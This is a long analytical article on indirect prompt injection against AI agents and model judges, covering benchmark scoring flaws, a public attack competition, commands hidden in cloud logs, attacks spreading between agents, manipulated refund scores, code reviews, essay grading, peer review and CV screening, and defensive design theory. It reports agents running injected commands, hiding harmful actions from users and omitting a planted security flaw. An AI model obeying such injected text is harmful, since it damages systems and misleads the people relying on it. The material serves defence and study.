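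These error rates do not describe simulators in general, because for six of their ten test tasks the researchers chose attacks that depend on the live machine. Also, none of the three benchmarks was designed for build pipelines. The comparison still shows that the risk can change while the model stays the same. In Cline's case, GitHub's new rule for discarding cache entries made an attack easier without any change to the bot.

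### Errors in counting successes

The scoring can also be wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark in which agents handle email, files and a database. The test software had silently failed to insert 39 of the 43 texts it was meant to inject, but still counted each case as an attack. It also recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required that tool. An agent that ignored the injection and ran the user's database query could therefore count as compromised.

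Shaw corrected the benchmark and scored 258 attack runs both by the name of the tool the agent used and by what the agent did with it. The attack success rate was 21.7% by the first measure and only 1.2% by the second. For one open model, the rate fell from a published 62.8% to zero. The model had read the injected text in 41 of 43 cases and never followed it, so it did resist those particular attacks.

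An attack success rate of zero can also mean that the model never read the attack. In the 2026 paper *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection*, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku used no tools in any of the four trials of one data-deletion attack, so it never reached the injected text. In a test involving access permissions, Haiku did read the injected instruction but did not change the permissions.

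An agent may also start on the attacker's task and fail to finish it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) notes that WASP, a benchmark for web agents, counts partial progress separately from completion. An agent that fails through incompetence can look safer than it is, and it may become more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

### A public competition

The security company Gray Swan, with government institutes and AI companies, ran a competition in which participants could revise their attacks as they went. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 8,648 attempts, about 3%, succeeded.

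Participants wrote one piece of content that an agent would read, such as an email, a web page or a comment in code. In one scenario, the user asked for urgent emails, and participants had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a model judged the answer.

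The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer passed the concealment test in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5% success rate. The more resistant models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. For a payment or a deletion, the rate of harmful actions matters most, because the damage is done whether or not the user finds out. Concealment matters more when the user could still undo the action.

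A low attack success rate per attempt did not protect a model from repeated attacks. Successes accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, and participants eventually broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues also re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on other models. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models in 44% to 81% of cases, whereas none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore develop attacks against a strong model and reuse them on others. Newer models may still be more resistant. Of the collected attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

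The researchers describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single injected text, because participants could see the conversation and knew the exact action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess both. But the rates are averages over novices and experts, so a skilled attacker could exceed them even with less information. Many of the tools returned simulated results, so the competition measured whether models would take harmful actions, not what effects those actions would have had.

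*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a systematic review of how attackers construct injections, found that about 2% of distinct submissions to two other competitions succeeded, a similar overall rate. In one of these competitions, participants favoured methods that standard benchmarks seldom include.

### Instructions hidden in cloud logs

Companies use agents to read the logs of their cloud services, diagnose faults and run commands to fix them. A stranger can often write to such a log without special access, because an application that fails on a user's input commonly records that input in its error message. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on 32 log entries and reports containing injected commands and 10 harmless ones, with five trials of each. The test software intercepted every command, so none took effect.

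| Model | Issued the injected command exactly | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command with no injection present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
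| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied an injected command, but it issued dangerous commands of its own in almost a fifth of the attack trials and in none of the harmless ones. The attacker's text had apparently changed the model's judgment of what needed fixing. This gives the attacker less control over the result than a copied command would, but the model's own command may still damage the system. Claude Opus 4.6 issued no more dangerous commands in total under attack than on harmless logs, so some of them probably come from its ordinary tendency to make repairs. Both comparisons are approximate because the harmless log entries described different incidents from the attacks.

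Recognising an attack did not reliably prevent a bad action. Sonnet flagged 72% of the attack trials and Opus 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from an injected command and then issued the rest of the command. Microsoft's screening product caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both flagged the same text when it appeared outside a log.

When Shah told the models to investigate but not make repairs, Llama still issued the injected command in 30% of trials, Gemini in 1.9%, and each of the others in less than 1%. This instruction also rules out the repairs that the company wanted the agent to make. An agent that can only read logs could not do this damage, so the rates show what the models attempt when they have unusually broad tools.

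Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a web application in which a manipulated model could make the server fetch addresses an attacker had chosen. They ran five attack scenarios against seven models and found that here, too, susceptibility varied substantially between models.

### Spread from one agent to another

In the attacks on ServiceNow and on Google's Agent Development Kit, a limited agent passed an outsider's request to a more powerful one. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, measured how often such hand-offs work. They tested three open-source frameworks in which several agents cooperate, often under an orchestrator model that decides which agent acts next.

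The attacker's web page or file imitated an error message. The agent that read it reported the error, the orchestrator took the report for genuine status information, and another agent then tried to run the attacker's code. The researchers had altered that last agent to record the attempt instead of running the code. The web attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and how it coordinated the agents. (Simple averages of the paper's results for individual models are somewhat higher, at about 48% to 77%.)

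With GPT-4o, the same attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, even though GPT-4o never ran such code when the user asked for it directly. Conventional injections almost never worked. In one run, a coding agent refused to write the malicious program, a file-reading agent wrote it with a warning not to execute it, and a third agent executed it. The group's behavior is therefore hard to predict from each agent's refusals. All the models date from 2024, so the rates may be much lower today.

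In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks through injected text in an outside service's responses succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 31% for attacks through messages between agents and 28% for attacks that spread through the orchestrator. The paper still ranks attacks through the orchestrator as the most damaging, because each success affects the whole system.

A false conclusion can spread even if no instruction does. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) describes a chain in which an attacker misleads a worker agent, which then reports to an aggregator that has seen neither the attack nor the original source. The aggregator repeated the worker's error in 751 of the 757 cases where the worker was fooled. This held for five aggregators from three companies, so a stronger model at the end of the chain adds little protection if it sees only the weaker model's report. When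 the aggregators also received the source, their errors fell to zero, although the workers were fooled just as often. This fix works only if the attacker cannot edit the source.

Injected instructions can also spread through files. In *CARI* (2026), a coding agent carried out an injected instruction and wrote it into a new file, where a fresh agent with no shared memory found it and did the same. With two of the models, GPT-5.4 mini and Codestral, the instruction persisted through all five hand-offs the researchers tried. They present this as proof that such a chain is possible, not as an estimate of how often it would continue. However, an agent in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) refused to broadcast an injected message to other agents through more than 14 variations of the request.

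### How well current models resist

AI companies now publish some injection results in system cards, the reports on safety tests that accompany new models. The results depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. According to the news site VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

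If those attempts had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded within 20 attempts in 98% of cases. The actual rise was much slower, which means that attempts succeeded easily in some cases and failed all 200 times in others. An average success rate therefore doesn't show which tasks are safe to automate.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attempts in May to hijack Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without external safeguards and 0.5% with them. When the safeguards were on and the model's extended reasoning was off, no attempt succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

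Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5, released in July, as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. But in a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts still succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, failure rates were low when the attack arrived directly in the conversation and higher when it arrived through tools and outside content, which is the route that matters for automated systems. In Shaw's corrected benchmark, one of the 43 fixed attacks succeeded against a version of GPT-5.6 with no added defence.

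The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance to indirect injection continued to improve in Anthropic's September models, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors in November. A company that calls one of these models from its own script may not get the safeguards built into Anthropic's browser or coding agent, so the rate without safeguards is more relevant to that company.

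## Experiments in which only the verdict is manipulated

In verdict manipulation, the attacker wants only to change a score or label, or to suppress a warning. Researchers measure the attack's effect by comparing a model's verdicts with and without the attacker's text. Most of the success rates in the experiments above count harmful tool calls, which this kind of attack does not involve.

### How a shifted score becomes a payment

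Suppose a shop's model gives each refund claim a fraud score from 0 to 1, and a script pays every claim that scores below 0.30. An attacker finds wording that lowers the score by 0.15. The script now pays a claim that would have scored 0.42, because its score drops to 0.27. It still refuses a claim that would have scored 0.80, because its score drops only to 0.65. The same error in the score costs the shop money only in the first case.

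If the threshold is t and the shift is d, the attack changes the outcome for claims with original scores from t up to t + d, which here means from 0.30 up to 0.45. The number of extra payments is

N × [F(t + d) − F(t)]

where N is the number of fraudulent claims that use the wording and F(x) is the share of them that would otherwise score below x. The harm therefore depends on how many claims lie just above the threshold, and the average shift alone does not reveal that.

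The shop could instead automatically pay claims that score below 0.20, send those from 0.20 to 0.50 to a person, and automatically refuse those above 0.50. The table shows the results of both rules for 1,000 fraudulent claims with invented scores.

| Score without the attack | Claims | One threshold, after the shift | Review band, after the shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.20 | 20 | Paid, as before | Paid, as before |
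| 0.20 to 0.30 | 30 | Paid, as before | Paid instead of reviewed |
| 0.30 to 0.35 | 30 | Paid instead of refused | Paid instead of reviewed |
| 0.35 to 0.45 | 90 | Paid instead of refused | Reviewed, as before |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | 60 | Refused, as before | Reviewed, as before |
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 250 | Refused, as before | Reviewed instead of refused |
| Above 0.65 | 520 | Refused, as before | Refused, as before |

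With one threshold, the attack raises the number of fraudulent payments from 50 to 170. With the review band, automatic payments rise only from 20 to 80, and an attacker would need a shift of more than 0.30 to turn an automatic refusal into an automatic payment. But the person now has 400 fraudulent claims to catch instead of 210, including 250 that the model would have refused without the attack. If the person approves more than 90 of the 400 (22.5%), the shop pays more fraudulent claims than it would have with the single threshold.

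### A review that leaves out the flaw

An attacker may also want the model to leave a problem unreported. Isbarov and colleagues tested this in GitInject, their live experiments on GitHub. They proposed a change that added a security module to a website's code, and they planted a flaw in the module's check of a secret token. The flaw could let an attacker work out the token by timing the responses. Claude flagged it in the control run. The researchers then added an instruction file that placed this kind of code outside the reviewer's scope. With that file in place, Claude reported only issues unrelated to security and wrote that the module handled the token comparison appropriately.

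All seven models that obeyed instruction files omitted the flaw. Three of them, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, also omitted it when a similar request came from the change description. The two Gemini models had resisted requests for a key made in the same way. A request to skip part of a review may be harder to recognise as an attack, since maintainers have ordinary reasons to limit what a reviewer looks at.

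The omission leaves no suspicious action for a guard to block. The agent reads the change and posts a comment, just as it would in an honest review, so a log of its tool calls would look normal. Removing its command-line access does not help, because the attack needs no commands. Only someone who already knew about the flaw would notice that the review should have mentioned it.

If a project automatically merges every change whose review reports no security problem, a review that misses a flaw leads the software to add the flawed code under the project's own authority. Isbarov and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the review missed the flaw, so their figures do not measure how often a merge would follow. Making the review advisory would prevent the automatic merge, but maintainers would still be reading a misleading review.

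A project could use Isbarov and colleagues' control as a safeguard by running each review with and without the contributor's instruction files and comparing the findings. This would roughly double the cost of reviewing and would not catch manipulation in the description or the code itself. The researchers did not test it as a defence.

### Models that grade answers and essays

Developers often use one model to judge another's answers. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, examined WebArena, which tests agents on web tasks. In two of its evaluation types, WebArena inserts the agent's final answer into the judge's prompt without separating it from the grading instructions. An agent can therefore write an answer that reads as guidance to the judge. The judge's verdict automatically decides the task's score, so a single manipulated verdict can turn a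 failure into a success. The direct effect is only a wrong entry in a results table, though people may choose a model based on it.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, cites success rates of 89% to 99% in one study and up to 73.8% in another, the latter against a small model from Google's Gemma family. Both figures are for attacks refined by an algorithm. A crude attack can also work. In the second study, a direct order to override the instructions did better than one of the more complicated methods on all five models.

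The size of the shift can vary widely between texts. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a test that added to each essay an instruction to award full marks. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, but individual gains ranged from 2 to 16 points. The grading prompt had no protection against injection, and the paper suggests that a better set-up would probably catch such instructions. The instruction would not reliably have raised a student six points short of a pass over the line, although it would have passed some students who were much further below it.

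### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

In June 2025, readers found hidden instructions in several preprints for any model reviewing the paper to be positive. Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review submissions, and some reviewers give the paper to a chatbot and submit what it writes. An editor then weighs the reviews and decides whether to accept the paper. The reviewer and the editor are both people, but a reviewer who copies the chatbot's verdict without reading the paper does not check it.

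*Publish to Perish* (2025) tried hidden text of this kind on two papers and found little effect. The model had already given the papers average ratings of 8.3 and 8 without the text, and it still listed weaknesses when the text told it not to. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) used about 1,000 model-written reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Simple injections raised acceptance to as much as 100%, but many of the models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers anyway, which leaves an attacker little to gain.

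Other estimates of the effect vary widely. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that a hidden request raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35, to 7.21. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites a rise from 5.34 to 7.99 in other work, where the lower starting score left more room for improvement. In that paper's own tests, hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

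An average rise in scores matters less to a conference than the number of rejected papers that would now get in. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) therefore counts how many papers that originally scored below 8, its threshold for acceptance, reach that score. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) found that commercial models mostly kept bad papers below the acceptance threshold even when the scores rose, while several open models moved papers from strong rejection to strong acceptance. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception among the commercial models and shifted consistently towards acceptance.

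Authors can also influence a model without hiding anything. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model reword only the abstract, about 3.5% of a paper's text, and keep the version that a model reviewer rated highest. They tested three styles of rewording on 80 rejected conference papers and 20 published journal articles. For about 38% of the conference papers, at least one style produced a statistically significant rise in the rating. Where it did, the average gain on a 10-point scale was 1.31 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The success rate exceeded 50% for papers that the model had originally recommended rejecting.

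Some of those successes are probably chance, but 38% is well above what chance would produce. With three styles and a 5% significance level, up to about 15% of papers would pass the test even if rewording did nothing. Ratings rose for more than 60% of papers if significance is ignored, but that is weak evidence, because the best of three ineffective rewordings would beat the original up to three times in four. Rewording a paper cost about $1 and took five minutes, and some of the gains carried over to reviewing models that the researchers had not used to choose the wording. A filter for hidden commands would not detect the rewording, and an editor could hardly forbid authors to improve an abstract. Li and colleagues warn that inflated reviews could change editors' recommendations.

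### What conferences and publishers have done

Two large machine learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, have responded to hidden instructions with penalties. ICLR treats a hidden instruction that leads to a positive model-written review as collusion. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection, and the conference may reject all of an author's submissions for one violation, even if some co-authors did not know about it.

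ICML also used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers put invisible text in every submission, telling a model to include two specific phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use the right pair by accident. The organisers found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had broken the rule. They rejected 497 papers because someone required to review in return for submitting the paper had broken the rule. A person checked every flagged review before the organisers acted.

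This is some of the best evidence that hidden text can get through a real review process. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. During the conference, hundreds of reviewers submitted the resulting text without noticing the planted phrases, although the method was publicly known for most of the review period. The instruction was harmless, and a model might be less willing to follow one that asked for undeserved praise. But the result shows that a review submitted under a person's name has not necessarily been checked by a person.

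The tactic is controversial. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the researcher Atito calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that doesn't solve the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, defends them as feasible and says researchers overwhelmingly supported their use.

Hidden instructions have also appeared in published papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports one in an article in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, has retracted. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis said the text breached its editorial policies. Its presence does not establish that any reviewer used a model, or that the text helped the paper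 get published.

### CV screening and content moderation

Job applicants also hide text in their CVs to influence automated screening. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a detector for such text on 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ. It flagged 2,030, or about 1%. They call this a lower bound because the detector can miss cases, but it also raises false alarms. In a manual check, about 86% of its detections were correct, which would reduce the rate to about 0.9%.

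More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained hidden skills, experience or job requirements rather than instructions. Some date from 2019, before model-based screening was common, so those applicants were probably trying to fool keyword searches. Tools that look for injected commands are poorly suited to finding this kind of text. In a test on 10,000 of the CVs, two existing detectors found only 5% and 7% of the manipulated ones. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the hidden text helped anyone get an interview.

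Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested the effect on rankings. They asked two models to rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job, first with unaltered CVs and then with a sentence added to one CV. The sentence either praised the candidate or ordered the model to rank the candidate first. In some pools all ten candidates had five years' experience, and in others half had ten years'. The table gives the average number of places gained.

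| Candidate with the added sentence | Type of sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of ten equal candidates | Praise | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| One of ten equal candidates | Order | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| One of the five stronger candidates | Praise | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| One of the five stronger candidates | Order | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| One of the five weaker candidates | Praise | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| One of the five weaker candidates | Order | 6.5 | 2.6 |

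Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality, and that it can "occasionally" lift a weaker candidate over a stronger one. This understates the effect of direct orders to DeepSeek. The five weaker candidates start no lower than eighth place on average, so a gain of 6.5 places puts a weaker candidate who uses injection at about 1.5, ahead of nearly all the stronger candidates. An employer who automatically interviewed the top three would usually invite this candidate.

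The gains shrank as more candidates used the same trick. When the candidates were equal, the gains approached zero once about 80% of them used it. But at the 1% rate in the hireEZ data, most manipulators in a pool of ten would be the only one. The experiment used invented CVs and ended at the ranking, without a hiring decision.

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that classified 150 pairs of LinkedIn profiles and job postings as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack counted as successful if it moved the candidate up a category. Text that altered the job's requirements succeeded in 33% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. Hidden keywords, which resemble the most common trick in the hireEZ data, succeeded in only 7% to 23% of cases for ten of the 12 configurations. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning setting from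 lowest to highest reduced attack success from about 95% to about 21%.

The defences made the screening harsher for honest candidates. Combining a warning in the prompt with special training reduced attack success by an average of 26.3 percentage points, but the share of unmanipulated profiles that the model classified as a potential or strong match also fell from 46.2% to 26.8%. If an employer automatically rejected all other applicants, the defence would exclude about two in five of the honest applicants who would otherwise have passed.

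There is much less evidence on content moderation and spam filters. Mu and colleagues mention moderation as a common use of language models but tested only CV screening. The scam page aimed at an AI ad reviewer and the malware with a planted weapons request, both described earlier, show that attackers try to influence such filters, but not how often they succeed. Spammers may have an advantage over job applicants, because they can send many versions of a message and quickly learn which ones arrive. Also, when a filter delivers or deletes messages automatically, nobody can correct its verdict before it acts.

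### Whether several judges help

A company might ask several models for a verdict and follow the majority. This works well if the models make independent mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. He estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

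n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best single judge beat the panel. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong on the same item. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so unanimous verdicts may be more reliable on clearer cases.

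*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops, and estimated that they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than every individual judge. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt.

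These studies measured ordinary mistakes. Attacks may make errors even more correlated because every judge receives the same manipulated text. Rewording that raised one model's review scores often raised another's, and many attacks in the Gray Swan competition also worked on other models.

Suppose 20% of attacks succeed against each of three judges. Taking a majority vote reduces the success rate to 10.4% if the judges fail independently, but leaves it at 20% if they all fail on the same attacks. Requiring all three to approve a payment would reduce the rate to 0.8% in the first case and leave it at 20% in the second. Requiring unanimous approval also makes it easier to block something, since an attacker who wants a rival's refund refused or a critic's post removed would have to manipulate only one judge.

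## Theory: how far damage can reach and what a design can guarantee

Experiments can test only some of the inputs an attacker might write, but a map of the system's design shows what an attacker could reach after manipulating a judgment, however unlikely that manipulation is. Some designs also come with a proof that certain damage cannot happen, whatever the attacker writes.

### Mapping the blast radius

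A defender can find a judgment's blast radius by drawing the system as a graph. Each node is something an attacker might influence, such as a label, a job or a published package. An arrow runs from one node to another if control of the first gives some control of the second. The arrows stand for data flows, credentials, shared storage and scheduled jobs. A guard removes an arrow only if it blocks every use of that link that an attacker could make. The blast radius of a judgment *j* is then

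B(*j*) = all nodes that can be reached from *j* along the remaining arrows

The defender computes it by marking every node the judgment points to, then every node those point to, and so on until no new nodes appear.

Suppose a project's triage bot labels new issues and can run commands on its machine. The project also has a nightly build that publishes preview versions.

| From | To | Kind of link |
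| --- | --- | --- |
| Bot's judgment | Issue labels | Data flow |
| Issue labels | Closed issues | Scheduled job that closes duplicates |
| Bot's judgment | Shared cache | Shared storage |
| Shared cache | Nightly build | Scheduled job |
| Nightly build | Publishing credential | Credential |
| Publishing credential | Preview version | Credential |
| Publishing credential | Production version | Credential |

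The blast radius contains all seven nodes in the second column. Even if the project requires a maintainer to approve its production job, this removes none of the arrows, because the path to the production version does not pass through that job. Cline's approval rule had the same gap. A credential needs arrows to everything it permits, even if the job normally uses it for one purpose. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions are authorised.

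If the maintainers split the credential so that the nightly build can publish only previews, the attacker can no longer reach the production version, but can still reach six nodes. If they instead stop the bot and the nightly build from sharing a cache, the attacker can reach only the labels and the closed issues. Doing both leaves the same two nodes, so the split credential looks redundant on the map. It is still worth having, because the map contains only the links that somebody thought of. If the bot could reach the nightly build in some other way, the split would keep the attacker away from production.

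The same tracing works inside a group of agents, where messages and stored memories are also links. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes an audit that starts from one agent's forged instruction to send emails without confirmation. It follows the instruction through that agent's reasoning and messages to a second agent, which bypasses the user's confirmation.

### Estimating the loss

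The map treats a link that works once in a thousand attempts like one that always works. A rough estimate of expected loss adds probabilities and costs:

E[loss] = N × p × Σ rᵢcᵢ

N is the number of items the model processes in a period, and p is the chance that an item carries a successful manipulation. For each effect i, rᵢ is the chance that the manipulated judgment leads to that effect, and cᵢ is the effect's cost. The sum covers every effect in the blast radius.

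Suppose the triage bot reads 10,000 issues a year and one in 10,000 manipulates it successfully. The project can then expect one manipulation a year. These figures and the others are invented.

| Effect | Chance of reaching it | Cost | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong label | 100% | $20 | $20 |
| Wrongly closed issue | 50% | $100 | $50 |
| Malicious preview version | 10% | $50,000 | $5,000 |
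| Malicious production version | 5% | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |

The expected loss is $105,070 a year. A more resistant model that halved p would reduce it to $52,535. Without improving the model, splitting the credential would reduce it to $5,070, and separating the caches to $70. In practice nobody knows p or the rᵢ this precisely, but the three changes would rank the same even if the estimates were far off, because the most expensive effects are reached through links that the maintainers can remove.

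An effect's cost depends on whether anyone can reverse it and on how soon somebody notices. A simple version is

c = u + h × t

where u is the damage that nobody can undo, h is the further damage per hour, and t is the number of hours until someone stops it. The $2,000,000 for a production release could consist of $400,000 of irreversible damage and $200,000 an hour for eight hours. Stopping it after two hours would reduce the cost to $800,000. A wrong label has almost no irreversible cost, whereas a payment to a stranger may be unrecoverable as soon as it leaves. Holding payments for a day makes them reversible for that day, but this helps only if someone notices the fraud in time, and a manipulated verdict often looks like any other. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, recommend that when software cannot cancel an action, it should record a compensating action or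 a limited plan for repair.

### When failures come together

Very different risks can have the same expected loss, because expected loss is an average. Suppose a supplier runs identical bots for 10,000 customers. Each bot has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given month, and each compromise costs $1,000, so the expected loss is $10,000 a month. If the bots fail independently, about ten are compromised each month, and almost never more than 25. If instead a single wording works on every bot, and an attacker finds such a wording in one month out of a thousand, the expected loss is the same, but the supplier loses nothing for years and then $10 million at once.

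Real cases probably fall in between. If the failures of any two bots have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of compromised customers is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where N is now the number of bots. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation about ten times as large as it would be with independent failures. The average can also become wrong. An incident team that can clean up after ten compromises in a day may need months for 10,000, so the cost of each one rises. The chance of success changes too, since an attacker who has found a wording that works will use it again.

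One input can defeat many separate checks. In Tensor Trust, an online game, each player protects an account with a prompt that tells a model to grant access only to someone who gives a secret code. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, found a single 18-character input in the game's records that had opened 43 accounts with 36 different codes. Each of the 43 prompts accepted its own code and refused a wrong guess, so testing each account separately could have found nothing wrong. Dongol selected these cases because the input worked on them, so they do not show how common such failures are.

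### Two rules of thumb

Developers often want a quicker test than a full map. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who can write the untrusted content can then have the agent read the private data and send it out. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, exploited all three. The rule covers only data theft, so it can miss a bot that wrongly approves a refund without sending any data out.

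Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as with a person's approval. An email assistant, for example, could read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to sensitive data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Meta's rule also allows an agent to change its combination during a session. It could browse the web and then look at internal systems if it permanently loses the ability to communicate in between.

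Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things "safe", although this pair can do harm without any private data. He is right, and the labelling bot has that pair. Meta says that following the rule is not sufficient protection and does not replace least privilege. Developers can also easily misapply the rule by looking only at an agent's direct permissions. The map shows that the hypothetical triage bot has access to sensitive systems through the cache, but a developer might conclude otherwise because the bot holds no publishing credential.

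### Proving that a restriction works

Turning such a rule into a guarantee requires a precise definition of security. The classical definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data. Dongol (2026) argues in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that this is too strict for useful agents. For example, a calendar assistant violates noninterference if it answers meeting requests with its user's availability, even though that is its job.

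Dongol instead compares the real agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same restrictions, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is secure if every leak it has also exists in the imaginary one. An injection that extracts a password reset code violates this definition, but one that gets the agent to reveal the user's availability doesn't, because an ordinary meeting request would reveal the same thing.

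By this standard, software outside the model can provably stop leaks by permanently withdrawing every tool that an injection could call, at or before the moment the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol's proof covers any model, however easily injections manipulate it, but it assumes that trusted software fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted and that each injection produces a single tool call. If the agent reads an email and loses its tools a step later, the injected call can happen in between.

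The restriction also blocks legitimate actions. An agent that loses its payment tool when it opens an invoice can't pay that invoice. Dongol notes that a system that refuses every action would pass the security test, so developers have to measure separately whether a system still completes its tasks.

### A planner and a quarantined reader

To keep more of an agent's usefulness, developers can divide the work between two models. The *planner* receives the user's request but no untrusted content, and chooses which tools to use. The *quarantined reader* processes the untrusted content but has no tools. Its answers go into variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without receiving their contents. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern.

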